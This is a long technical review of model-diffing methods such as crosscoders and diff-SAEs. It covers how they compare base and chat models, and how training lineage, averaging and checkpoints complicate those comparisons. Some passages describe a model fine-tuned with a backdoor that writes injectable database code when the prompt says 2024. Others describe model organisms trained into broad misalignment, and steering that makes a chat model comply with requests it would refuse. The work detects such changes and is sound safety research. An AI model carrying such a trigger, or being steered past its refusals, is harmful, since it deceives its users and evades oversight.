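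The KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than the result with the more chat-specific half of the latents. An ordinary question has only a handful of template tokens around it, but they can affect the answer because attention heads in the later layers copy information from earlier positions to the current token. If the chat model's activations at the end of the user's turn already represent a decision to refuse, the later layers can use that information while generating the answer, even when the activations on the answer itself come from the base model.

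Minder and colleagues cite other studies in which chat models gather information at template tokens, including information that refusals depend on. They also note that much of the gap remains. A divergence of 0.507 is about the same as the divergence between 0.9 and 0.5 in the two-token example.

Because the template often breaks the base model, some of the effect of swapping in the chat model's activations may come from repairing that damage rather than from adding what chat-tuning taught. Repeating the test with Kissane's plain "User" and "Assistant" markers would show how much.

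### Training a dictionary on the difference

In June 2025, Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the crosscoder study, described a simpler method in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's and trained an ordinary SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on the difference.

The subtraction changes which mistakes are costly. A crosscoder's loss adds the squared errors in the two models, ‖ε^chat‖² + ‖ε^base‖². A diff-SAE's loss is the squared error in the difference. For a crosscoder, that quantity would be

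$$\|\varepsilon^{chat} - \varepsilon^{base}\|^2 = \|\varepsilon^{chat}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{base}\|^2 - 2\,\varepsilon^{chat}\cdot\varepsilon^{base}$$

Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction error is (1, 0) for both models. The errors cancel when we subtract one reconstruction from the other, so the reconstructed difference between the models is exact. If the errors are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the reconstructed difference has a squared error of 4. The crosscoder's loss is 2 in both cases, so training does not favor the first.

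Dumas, Minder and Nanda repeated the patching test with both methods:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by its error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The researchers also tried adding only the latents with low scaling ratios. The crosscoder closed roughly 10% to 20% of the gap, while the diff-SAE closed more than 40%. The comparison wasn't even, because the diff-SAE had many more of these latents, but its advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. As a control, the researchers trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each number in Gemma's activation vector. Its latents with ratios below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap, those below 0.6 closed 55%, and the whole dictionary closed 82%.

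The diff-SAE explained only 82% of the variance in the difference between the two models' activations, but it accounted for most of the behavioural gap between them. The researchers suggest that some of the activation difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

The diff-SAE results are strong evidence, but they cover only one pair of models at one layer. They have also been reviewed less thoroughly than the crosscoder work. They come from a forum post, while the crosscoder paper by Minder and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

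A diff-SAE can't capture anything that subtraction removes. The hypothetical cases below show how strongly each model represents a concept on the tokens where the diff-SAE's latent fires.

| What chat-tuning did | Size in base model | Size in chat model | Difference | Base size divided by chat size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created the concept | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled a weak concept | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
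| Strengthened a strong concept | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Moved an old concept to these tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The diff-SAE receives the same input in all four cases. A researcher can separate the second and third from the rest by applying latent scaling to the two models' activations, but still can't tell the first from the last. If chat-tuning rotated a concept's direction, the diff-SAE receives the new direction minus the old one, which matches neither model's direction for that concept. A crosscoder would keep both directions and show the angle between them. The diff-SAE is therefore better than a crosscoder at capturing how much changed, but worse at showing what in each model produced the change.

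Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried two other dictionaries. With an SAE trained only on the chat model, they used latent scaling to pick out chat-specific latents and found many more than with the crosscoder. They expect this SAE to have trouble with concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts, for which a crosscoder would learn separate latents. They also looked for latents in a base model's SAE that became more active in the chat model, an approach that OpenAI had used successfully on a model that became misaligned after narrow training. On Gemma, the latents they found weren't interpretable. They list several possible reasons, including template tokens, a base SAE that was too small, and a difference between base and chat too large for the method.

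This last failure is slight evidence against the view that chat-tuning mostly reuses old concepts. If that view were right, the reuse should be easy to see in the base model's dictionary, but a weak SAE could explain the result just as well.

After these comparisons, they doubt that crosscoders should be the default dictionary for model diffing. I think that doubt is justified for measuring a change in behaviour, but crosscoders still give information that a diff-SAE discards and that helps in deciding whether a concept is old or new.

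### From latents to particular answers

At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE of about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same pair. They looked for the latents behind particular answers instead of scoring the whole dictionary. They picked a token on which the base and chat models' predictions differ strongly, estimated how much each latent would reduce the KL divergence there, and kept the one with the largest estimated effect.

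In one conversation where the chat model refused an inappropriate prompt, the key token was "you". The base model put 99% of its probability on a quotation mark instead. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the offensive phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Adding the chosen latent's direction to the base model's activations halved the KL divergence at that point.

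Another latent mainly makes a phrase less likely. The researchers combined the base model's lower layers with the chat model's upper layers and had this hybrid complete a greeting that began "I'm here to help with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and in 2% when they added the latent's direction. Chat-tuning evidently teaches a model to avoid some phrases as well as to use others, and a researcher who looks only at what latents make more likely would miss this.

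Aranguri and colleagues used the same method to find latents for role-play and for expressing uncertainty. Subtracting the role-play latent stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre request that it would otherwise refuse. These latents are useful for steering the model's behaviour, but the team describes the findings, which come from a two-week project, as preliminary.

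### Models with a planted change

A high score in the patching test doesn't show that a dictionary has split the change into the right pieces. To check that, researchers need a pair in which they know what changed, so they fine-tune a model themselves.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code. The training examples were safe when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when it gave 2024 they had a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into the database. Kumar looked for a single latent that fires on prompts with the year 2024 and on no others, and scored candidates from 0 to 1. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01.

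The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. But 500 prompts contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms and a recall of 0.25, the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The diff-SAE reached the ceiling. The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret because the crosscoder may have been poorly trained. Kumar trained it with an L1 penalty on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million.

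Kassem and colleagues tested their Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss term for the difference between the models, on ten models with a planted change. Researchers had trained six on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. They had trained two on false facts, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. One gives hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one expresses a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. Kassem and colleagues counted a success when a latent fired on related text and its direction brought out or suppressed the planted behaviour.

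| Method | Models with the relevant latent found |
| --- | --- |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with a reserved group of shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the study gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

The second method, the remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six of the ten models, while the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. Based on the successes that Kassem and colleagues list, the remedy's four misses appear to be the cake model and the three harmful-advice models built on Llama. It succeeded on all three harmful-advice models built on Qwen. Since models with the same origin and similar training succeed or fail together, the ten are closer to five or six independent tests. The Delta-Crosscoder still did better, but its lead is weaker evidence than it would be if all ten tests were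 independent.

In a test for false alarms, a Delta-Crosscoder trained on two identical copies of a Llama chat model learned no one-sided latents. This is the easiest possible test, because the difference between identical models is zero on every token. A harder test would be to fine-tune a model on ordinary text and see whether the method reports a special behaviour that isn't there.

They also added the recovered directions to the models from before the extra training. The harmful-advice direction made a well-behaved model give harmful answers. The researchers take this to mean that the capability was already present but inactive, which fits the reuse view. But the cake direction made a model that had never seen the planted documents endorse 450°F, which it had correctly rejected without steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that steering can produce a behaviour through an unintended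 route, so success in the original model is weak evidence that it already had the concept.

### Why planted changes may be easier to find

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Nanda and others, 2025) gives a reason for caution about all these tests. It covers 33 models with planted changes and uses no dictionary. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into the words they most strongly suggest, and also used them to steer the model.

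That was often enough to identify the training. A model trained on false baking facts produced cooking words from web text unrelated to baking, and a model trained on risky investments started giving stock tips when steered. Given these results, an AI agent was more than 30 times as successful at identifying the specific details of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models.

The researchers suspect overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input, so the change shows up even on unrelated text. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

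The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models, because chat-tuning data cover thousands of subjects and no single topic should affect how the model processes unrelated text. The warning also applies to the Delta-Crosscoder. Its results were about as informative as the simple averages on the harmful-advice and false-fact models, and the averages did better on the cat-loving model. If five tokens of web text are enough to reveal a planted change, finding that change is only a modest test of a dictionary.

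A narrow change is also small enough to summarise. Of the three latents that Kassem and colleagues examined in each model, often only the first had an effect. Chat-tuning can't be summarised by so few latents. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to a model, and nobody has a list of the true changes to check them against. Success on a planted change shows that a method can find a main effect when there is one, while the patching test on Gemma measures how much of a broad change a whole dictionary captures. Even if a diff-SAE does well on both, researchers can still miss an unexpected behaviour if its latent is among the thousands that no one has examined.

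In a reply under *SAE on activation differences*, one of its writers said they had learned from comparing a chat model with its base that the two differ in too many ways at once. The writer added that comparisons between closer checkpoints would be easier to interpret.

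## Is the released base model where the chat model's training began?

These comparisons all assume that chat-tuning started from the published base model and ended with the published chat model. This assumption may be wrong, because a developer can tune a slightly different copy of the pretrained weights or combine several tuned models into one. The differences between the two released models then include changes that no chat-tuning run made.

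Write θ_base for the published base weights, θ_start for the weights from which chat-tuning actually began, and θ_chat for the chat weights. Then

$$\theta_{chat} - \theta_{base} = (\theta_{chat} - \theta_{start}) + (\theta_{start} - \theta_{base})$$

The difference between the chat model and the released base model is the effect of chat-tuning alone if the developer published the exact weights it tuned. If it tuned a checkpoint from before the end of pretraining, the difference also includes the rest of pretraining in reverse. A crosscoder could then seem to show chat-tuning removing a concept that the base model learned only after that checkpoint.

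### Averages of several runs

Many developers train several versions of a chat model and average their weights, number by number. With K versions, the released model is

$$\theta_{chat} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^{(k)}$$

Suppose a hypothetical network has three weights, and two tuning runs start from the same base. The strength of refusal is the product of the first two weights. For example, one might detect a harmful request and the other turn that detection into a refusal. The third weight alone sets how strongly the model favours a stock opening phrase.

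| Model | First weight | Second weight | Refusal | Stock phrase (third weight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Run B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4 |

Both runs raised refusal to 4, but in the average it is 6.25, which neither run reached. The stock phrase is at half strength in the average, although one run learned it fully and the other not at all. A researcher who compared the average with the base would measure both values correctly but would be wrong to conclude that either change happened during training. The question of whether refusal or the stock phrase formed first also has no single answer, because run B never learned the phrase.

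Real runs that share a starting point and most of their data should end much closer together than these two. Developers also keep an averaged model because it performs well, so a released average probably resembles the models that went into it. The net difference from the base is still worth measuring, but it isn't the history of a single run.

Google's Gemma team writes in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it tunes each model on supervised examples, applies RLHF, and then averages "the models obtained after each phase". This could mean that the team averaged the supervised model with the RLHF model, or that it averaged several models within each phase. The team also averages models from runs of the whole pipeline with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. On either reading, no single training run passed through the weights of the released chat models, so an archive of every training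 checkpoint would not contain them.

Similarly, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters at each stage of post-training (the reward model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO). The published base model is itself an average of checkpoints from the last phase of pretraining, when Meta was lowering the learning rate.

The two kinds of average are not equally troublesome. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examines averages of neighbouring checkpoints from one run, as a remedy for benchmark scores that fluctuate as training goes on:

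$$\bar{\theta}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t}\theta_i$$

Here m is the number of recent checkpoints, from 2 to 20 in the experiments. An average of these checkpoints stays near the end of the training run, so the Llama base model is probably close to weights that pretraining passed through. However, according to the study, averaging weights can introduce artefacts. The study's alternative, running every checkpoint and combining the outputs, avoids these artefacts but takes more compute.

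*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, lists more ambitious uses of merging. Cohere merges experts, models tuned separately for different abilities, into one model, so a trait that only one expert learned may be diluted in the released model. Another technique merges an expert with its own base to recover abilities that the expert had lost. Merging them in equal parts halves every weight change, so a diff would find the right changes but understate their original size.

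### Influence that passes through the data

Meta repeated its chat-tuning procedure in six rounds, each time collecting new human preferences and new synthetic examples from its latest models. In the supervised stage it fine-tuned "the pre-trained language model", which suggests that each round started again from the base model rather than continuing from the previous round's chat model. If so, the earlier chat models influenced the released one through the training data they generated, not by passing on their weights. For each human prompt, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers from the latest chat model and kept the one that its reward model scored highest.

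A habit could therefore arise in the third round's model, enter the fourth round's examples and end up in the released model. Checkpoints from the last round would show the model learning the habit but not where the habit came from.

Meta reports a similar case. In the early rounds, it found too many emojis and exclamation points in its data, so it wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. It also limited how many examples contained phrases like "I'm sorry". Most of the data came from models, so some early chat models presumably had these habits. Outsiders could not have learned this by comparing the released base and chat models.

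Some of the chat-tuning data came from models on other branches. Meta split off a copy of the main pretraining run and continued it on about a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It tuned this code expert and used it to help produce training examples in later rounds. Until pretraining was complete, annotators also used a multilingual expert, which Meta had trained on 90% multilingual tokens, to help collect data in other languages, so Meta was gathering chat-tuning data before the published base model existed.

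The Llama pair is still useful for finding what changed. The material Meta has not released consists of several sets of runs, linked by model averaging and by text that one set generated for the next, rather than a single series of checkpoints between base and chat.

### Distillation and pruning

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that actually came next. In distillation, it learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. The Gemma team trained the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2 this way, by minimising

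$$-\sum_{w} q(w)\,\ln p(w)$$

Here q(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to token w as the next one, and p(w) is the student's.

Suppose a web page contains "Can you help me?" and the reply is "No". Ordinary training raises the probability of "No". In distillation, a teacher model might give "Yes" 0.6, "Sure" 0.2 and "No" 0.2, and training moves the student towards all three probabilities. If the teacher was trained on a lot of assistant dialogue, the student can learn from these probabilities how an assistant tends to reply, even when the text contains no assistant.

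Google says it fine-tuned the pretrained models, so distillation does not change where the chat model's training began. It does make the base model a less neutral point of comparison, because some of what looks like reuse of concepts from web text might come from the teacher. For example, *Base LLMs refuse too* concluded that chat-tuning strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. The 9B base could have learned to refuse from web pages or from its teacher, and comparing the pair cannot show which. This doubt does not apply to Lu and colleagues' finding that the 27B base already has the directions that separate consultants from ghosts, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch rather than by distillation.

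Distilling from a teacher model can have a large effect. In one of the Gemma team's tests, a 2B model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, while one distilled from a 7B model averaged 67.7.

The chat-tuning of Gemma 2 also used a larger teacher model. The teacher generated most of the answers in the supervised examples, and the team ran distillation on text that the student had produced. A chat-specific latent in Gemma 2 2B, such as the one for requests to summarise, may therefore correspond to something the teacher already had. The diff correctly shows that the chat model has the latent and the base lacks it, but a researcher who looked for the cause only in the examples might miss the teacher's role.

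Pruning raises a harder problem. A developer removes layers or neurons from a large model and trains what is left to recover its abilities. If the developer prunes first, publishes the result as a base and then tunes it, the chat model's training began from the released base. If the developer instead tunes the large model and then prunes the tuned and untuned versions separately, it did not. The two small models would have the same shape, and a crosscoder would train on them normally, but part of the difference between them would come from the separate rounds of pruning and recovery.

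This question is still open for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the pairs Minder and colleagues compared. Meta's 2024 report describes the 8B, 70B and 405B models, so its account of model averaging and tuning rounds may not hold for the 1B. The BatchTopK crosscoder found far fewer chat-only latents in the 1B pair than in Llama 3.1 8B. This could be because the model is smaller, the tuning was lighter or the base model had inherited more chat features, but the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

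### Chat data in pretraining, and chat models with no base

A developer can also mix conversations into pretraining. Even if the chat model was trained from the published base, comparing the two would then miss the part of the change that happened during pretraining.

Suppose a latent marks the end of a user's request, and its direction has length 1 in the chat model. If the base model never saw conversations, its direction might have length 0.1, which gives a decoder norm difference of 0.95 and makes the latent chat-only. If pretraining included conversations, the base direction might have length 0.7. The decoder norm difference would then be 0.65, and the latent would look like an existing concept that chat-tuning strengthened somewhat, even though the chat model could be the same in both cases.

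Galichin and colleagues attribute the good results of their Qwen2.5 SAEs on conversations to "substantial conversation data" in pretraining. They cite nothing for this claim, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis. They trained the SAEs for all six pairs on the same kind of web text, so the Qwen SAEs had no special training on conversations. The explanation therefore works only if Qwen's base model represents conversations and web text similarly, and conversations in pretraining are one of several possible reasons it might.

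If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the case for reusing base SAEs, because a base SAE could transfer well to the Qwen chat models even if chat-tuning a plain base model would have required new concepts. It also makes model families hard to compare. A smaller diff in Qwen than in Gemma would not show that Alibaba's chat-tuning changes a model less than Google's.

Some chat models have no identified base model to compare them with. Qwen, as noted earlier, names none for Qwen3.8-27B. A researcher could use the base from an earlier release of the same shape, but the effects of any further pretraining would then be mistaken for effects of chat-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder doesn't need the models to share an ancestor, so it would be a reasonable choice here as long as the differences it found weren't attributed to chat-tuning.

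### Checks an outsider can run

Documents come first: which base the chat model's page names, and whether the technical report mentions averages, teachers or conversations in pretraining. After that, researchers can examine the weights, which need no text and no dictionary. For each weight matrix W in layer l, they can compute

$$r_l = \frac{\|W_l^{chat} - W_l^{base}\|}{\|W_l^{base}\|}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers. A value of 0 means that the matrix is identical in the two models. If every matrix up to some layer has a value of 0, chat-tuning left those layers frozen, and the activations there can't differ. Two unrelated models whose matrices have equal size and no correlation would give a value of about 1.41, the square root of 2. A chat model tuned from the published base should be far below that.

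Intermediate values are harder to interpret, so they need a reference for comparison. OLMo 2 7B can provide one, since its developers released the model after every training stage. Researchers can also fine-tune the published base on public conversations and measure how much each layer changes.

A small distance between the base and chat models is less reassuring if the chat model is an average of several training runs. If four runs start at the base and each moves a distance L at right angles to the others, their average is only L/2 from the base. An averaged chat model can therefore look as though training barely changed it. Averaging runs that began at the published base can't produce an unusually large distance, because the averaged model is never further from the base than the runs' mean distance from it.

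Gemma v1 2B, the pair on which SAE transfer failed, is a reason for caution because its base and chat weights are unusually far apart. Its documented training is among the simplest. *Gemma* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, and its section on tuning mentions no averaging. The RLHF stage used what Google calls a novel algorithm, which might have moved the weights far from the published base. Chat-tuning might also have started from a different checkpoint. The distance alone doesn't favor either explanation.

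"Gemma v1" can also mean either of two chat model versions. The report gives its main human-preference results for version 1.1 and puts those for version 1.0 in an appendix. If a study doesn't record which version it used, readers can't be sure which chat model it compared, as well as which base model that chat model's training started from.

Google's tuning data allow a more specific test. It tuned Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 on English-only examples, but their vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens covers many languages. Each token has a row in the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. If the rows for Georgian letters, for example, differ between the released base and chat models as much as the rows for common English words do, something other than the words in the chat data changed them. One possible cause is that tuning started from a different checkpoint. This wouldn't be proof,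 because Gemma uses the same table to predict the next token, so every training step also adjusts the rows of tokens that don't appear in the data.

Comparing activations is quicker but gives weaker evidence about lineage, since heavy tuning and a different starting point both lower the similarity. In the course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, similarity was close to 1 on the first token for both the Mistral and Gemma pairs. After a few more tokens, it settled at a high level for Mistral and a much lower one for Gemma. Averaging over very short texts would hide most of this difference.

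### The tokens that only chat uses

Google reserves special tokens in Gemma's vocabulary for the chat template, where they mark speakers and turns. If pretraining never used these tokens, their embedding rows should change more during chat-tuning than the rows for ordinary words. Rows that hardly change suggest that pretraining already used the template or that the developer froze the embeddings.

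A simple way to tell these apart is to run the base model on a question in the chat template. If it answers fluently, it has probably seen the template before. Kissane found that Gemma 2's template often breaks its base model, which suggests that this base had not seen it. Running the same test on Qwen2.5 would directly check what Galichin and colleagues assume.

Any shared prompt format puts one of the models at a disadvantage. Google warns that a Gemma chat model will very likely give worse answers without the chat template, because it was trained with one, while the template can disrupt the base model's output. Some of any measured difference will therefore come from one model being given an unfamiliar format.

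Llama required more intervention. Its template wraps the name of each speaker in a header and ends each turn with its own marker. Because of the unusual embeddings mentioned earlier, Minder and colleagues replaced three of these tokens before training their crosscoders:

| Llama template token | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Marker that opens the header | Two line breaks |
| Marker that closes the header | Four hash signs |
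| Marker that ends the turn | Four hash signs |

The same four hash signs now close a header and end a turn, so only the context distinguishes the two uses. Meta also did not tune the chat model on this format. These substitutions made the comparison possible, but they removed the kind of tokens that activate many of Gemma's chat-only latents. The Llama and Gemma experiments therefore differ in the input the researchers gave the models as well as in how the developers made them.

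Meta left the header and turn-ending tokens out of the DPO loss because training on them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The model therefore probably learned when to end a turn mostly in the supervised stage.

### What is known of each pair

| Pair | Lineage | What to check before treating it as a before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1, 2B and 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF; Google's account of tuning mentions no averaging | Which chat version (1.0 or 1.1); why the 2B weights are so far apart |
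| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Google distilled the bases from a teacher and averaged the chat weights | How much of the base's chat-like behaviour came from the teacher |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Google trained the base from scratch and averaged the chat weights | Distance from the base by layer |
| Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 | Google describes Gemma 4's chat-tuning as similar to Gemma 3's | Whether Google used averaging or a teacher, as for Gemma 2 |
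| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | The base is an average of late checkpoints; Meta averaged models at each tuning stage, over six rounds | Whether tuning began from the published average |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Later than Meta's 2024 report | Whether Meta pruned or distilled it from a larger model, and in what order |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Meta averaged checkpoints, according to İrsoy and colleagues | Which base the chat model started from |
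| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Galichin and colleagues say, without a citation, that pretraining included many conversations | Whether the base answers normally in the chat template |
| Qwen3, 8B | A base and one final chat model, with nothing between | Averaging, and conversations in pretraining |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | The chat model's page names the base; the base's page lists "Pre-training & Post-training" as its stage | Whether the base has already had some chat-tuning |
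| Qwen3.8, 27B | Qwen names no base | Whether any earlier base is close enough to use |
| OLMo 2, 7B | The developers released the model after every tuning stage | Nothing further for most purposes; a reference for the other pairs |

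## What do saved checkpoints show that the endpoints hide?

Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, a family of language models made for research on training, comes with 154 checkpoints from each pretraining run, and the developers of OLMo and Tülu 3 released checkpoints of their chat models from the end of each tuning stage. Researchers can compare the first and last checkpoints of such a run, as they would have to with Gemma or Llama, and then check how the intermediate ones change their conclusions.

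A simple score helps here. Write *s* for some quantity, such as the strength of a latent, and measure it at every checkpoint. Then divide its net change by the sum of all its changes along the way:

$$\text{directness} = \frac{|s_T - s_0|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |s_t - s_{t-1}|}$$

The score is 1 if the quantity only rose or only fell, and 0 if it changed and then returned to its starting value. A latent that rose from 0 to 10 and then fell to 8 has a net change of 8 and a total movement of 12, so it scores 8/12, or 0.67. Even when the score is 1, the endpoints don't show when the change happened. Adding checkpoints can lower the score but not raise it, because each one may reveal another reversal. Some of these reversals will be measurement noise.

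### Features that came and went in pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Xuyang Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder on 32 snapshots at once for each of two Pythia models (160M and 6.9B), using the middle layer and 800 million tokens of text. Each feature has one strength and 32 directions, one per snapshot, and the length of a direction indicates how strongly the model had the feature at that point. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to detect features in the activations. The classifiers made more errors at snapshots where the direction was short (an average correlation of −0.87).

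Some features already existed in the random network. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same step, most features' directions turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, then rotated only slowly. Comparing the random network with the finished one would reveal the new features and the turned directions, but not that the turn happened in the first 1% of training.

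Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots, which is encouraging for endpoint comparison. The figure understates how persistent they were, because 20 of the 32 snapshots came from before step 10,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 21 snapshots, or 66%, so most features lasted nearly as long as they could have.

The features that did a particular job changed more often. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, then features that recognise the phrase in between. Three features were in turn the largest contributor to the right answer. The finished model shows which feature contributes most at the end, but not that the other two did earlier.

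The number of temporary features that researchers find depends heavily on their earliest checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the matrix that turns a model's last activation into next-token scores. In a dictionary of features for Pythia-1B, 24% peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02%, even though step 256 is less than 0.2% of the way through training. The proportions also varied by model. Nearly all the features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, and most in OLMo 2 7B emerged late.

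Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints but estimated how much each latent affected the model's answers. They studied models of about a billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and multilingual BLOOM families. From each they picked four checkpoints where accuracy on a grammar test or the activations had shifted, and they trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. They then estimated how much removing each latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form.

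The table gives examples from Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Each number is the latent's effect at that checkpoint as a share of its total effect over all three.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion | Directness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The letters "ans" in various words | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
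| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The word or word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nouns of several words, mostly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Comparing only the first and last columns describes the first two latents correctly. It shows the plural-noun latent growing but misses that this latent had been more important earlier. The "man" latent looks like a stable part of the model, and the scientific one doesn't appear. Test accuracy doesn't reveal these changes, since it stayed above 90% from 4 billion tokens onward.

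However, the shares measure importance for only one grammar task, so the "man" latent may still have been active at 4 billion tokens while the model relied on other latents for that task. Bayazit and colleagues also found relatively few latents that mattered at the first and last checkpoints but not in the middle, and most of those were hard to interpret.

### A skill that faded while the loss kept falling

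The best-known case of a temporary mechanism concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image that the network had to label. The network could find the matching image in the prompt and copy its label or, because each character kept the same label throughout training, memorise every label.

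To tell these strategies apart, the researchers randomly labeled characters 0 or 1, so that only a network that used the prompt could beat 50%. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. The network had gradually replaced copying from the prompt with memory. Deeper networks were no better at keeping the skill, but a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it.

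Earlier research with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, and the skill looked permanent. Most of the 2023 runs were 100 times as long. So an endpoint comparison could suggest either that training created this skill or that the network never had it, depending on when the run stopped.

The 2023 work showed that the skill can fade. In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaced it, using a network with only two layers of attention heads and a prompt of two labelled images. By the end of training, the network had a hybrid strategy. It remembered the query image's label and looked for that label in the prompt, ignoring which image the label was attached to.

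In the finished network, the second layer finds and copies the label, but it depends heavily on the first. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer's heads copy cut accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the first layer's contribution to how those heads find the label cut accuracy to 57.5%. Yet a single-layer network can learn the same strategy, so the dependence seems unnecessary.

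The checkpoints suggest why the layers depend on each other. The second layer's heads formed while the network was still learning from the prompt, which does require two layers. The later strategy reused those heads almost unchanged, and the switch came from the first layer's heads, which stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the final second layer into each earlier checkpoint. After the first phase of training, the hybrids behaved almost exactly as the real checkpoints had. An analyst with only the finished network could have found the dependence between the layers, but would have had no evidence that it was left over from another strategy.

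These are small networks trained on an artificial task, and no one has shown that a large chat model loses in-context learning in this way. They do show that a mechanism can disappear while the loss improves, and that parts of it can remain in the mechanism that replaces it.

### Testing whether one mechanism needed another

Checkpoints can also show the order in which mechanisms form. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder on Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which recognise that a sequence from earlier in the text is repeating, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work in which induction relied on heads that look at the previous token, but it doesn't prove that the induction features depended on the previous-token features.

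Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the study behind Saphra's example of a masked language model, tested dependence by interfering with training. The internal structure in that example, attention heads that link grammatically related words such as a verb and its object, appeared abruptly, and the model's score on a test of difficult grammar jumped shortly afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

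The researchers then added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between related words. The table gives averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Linking related words | Loss | Grammar score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
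| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

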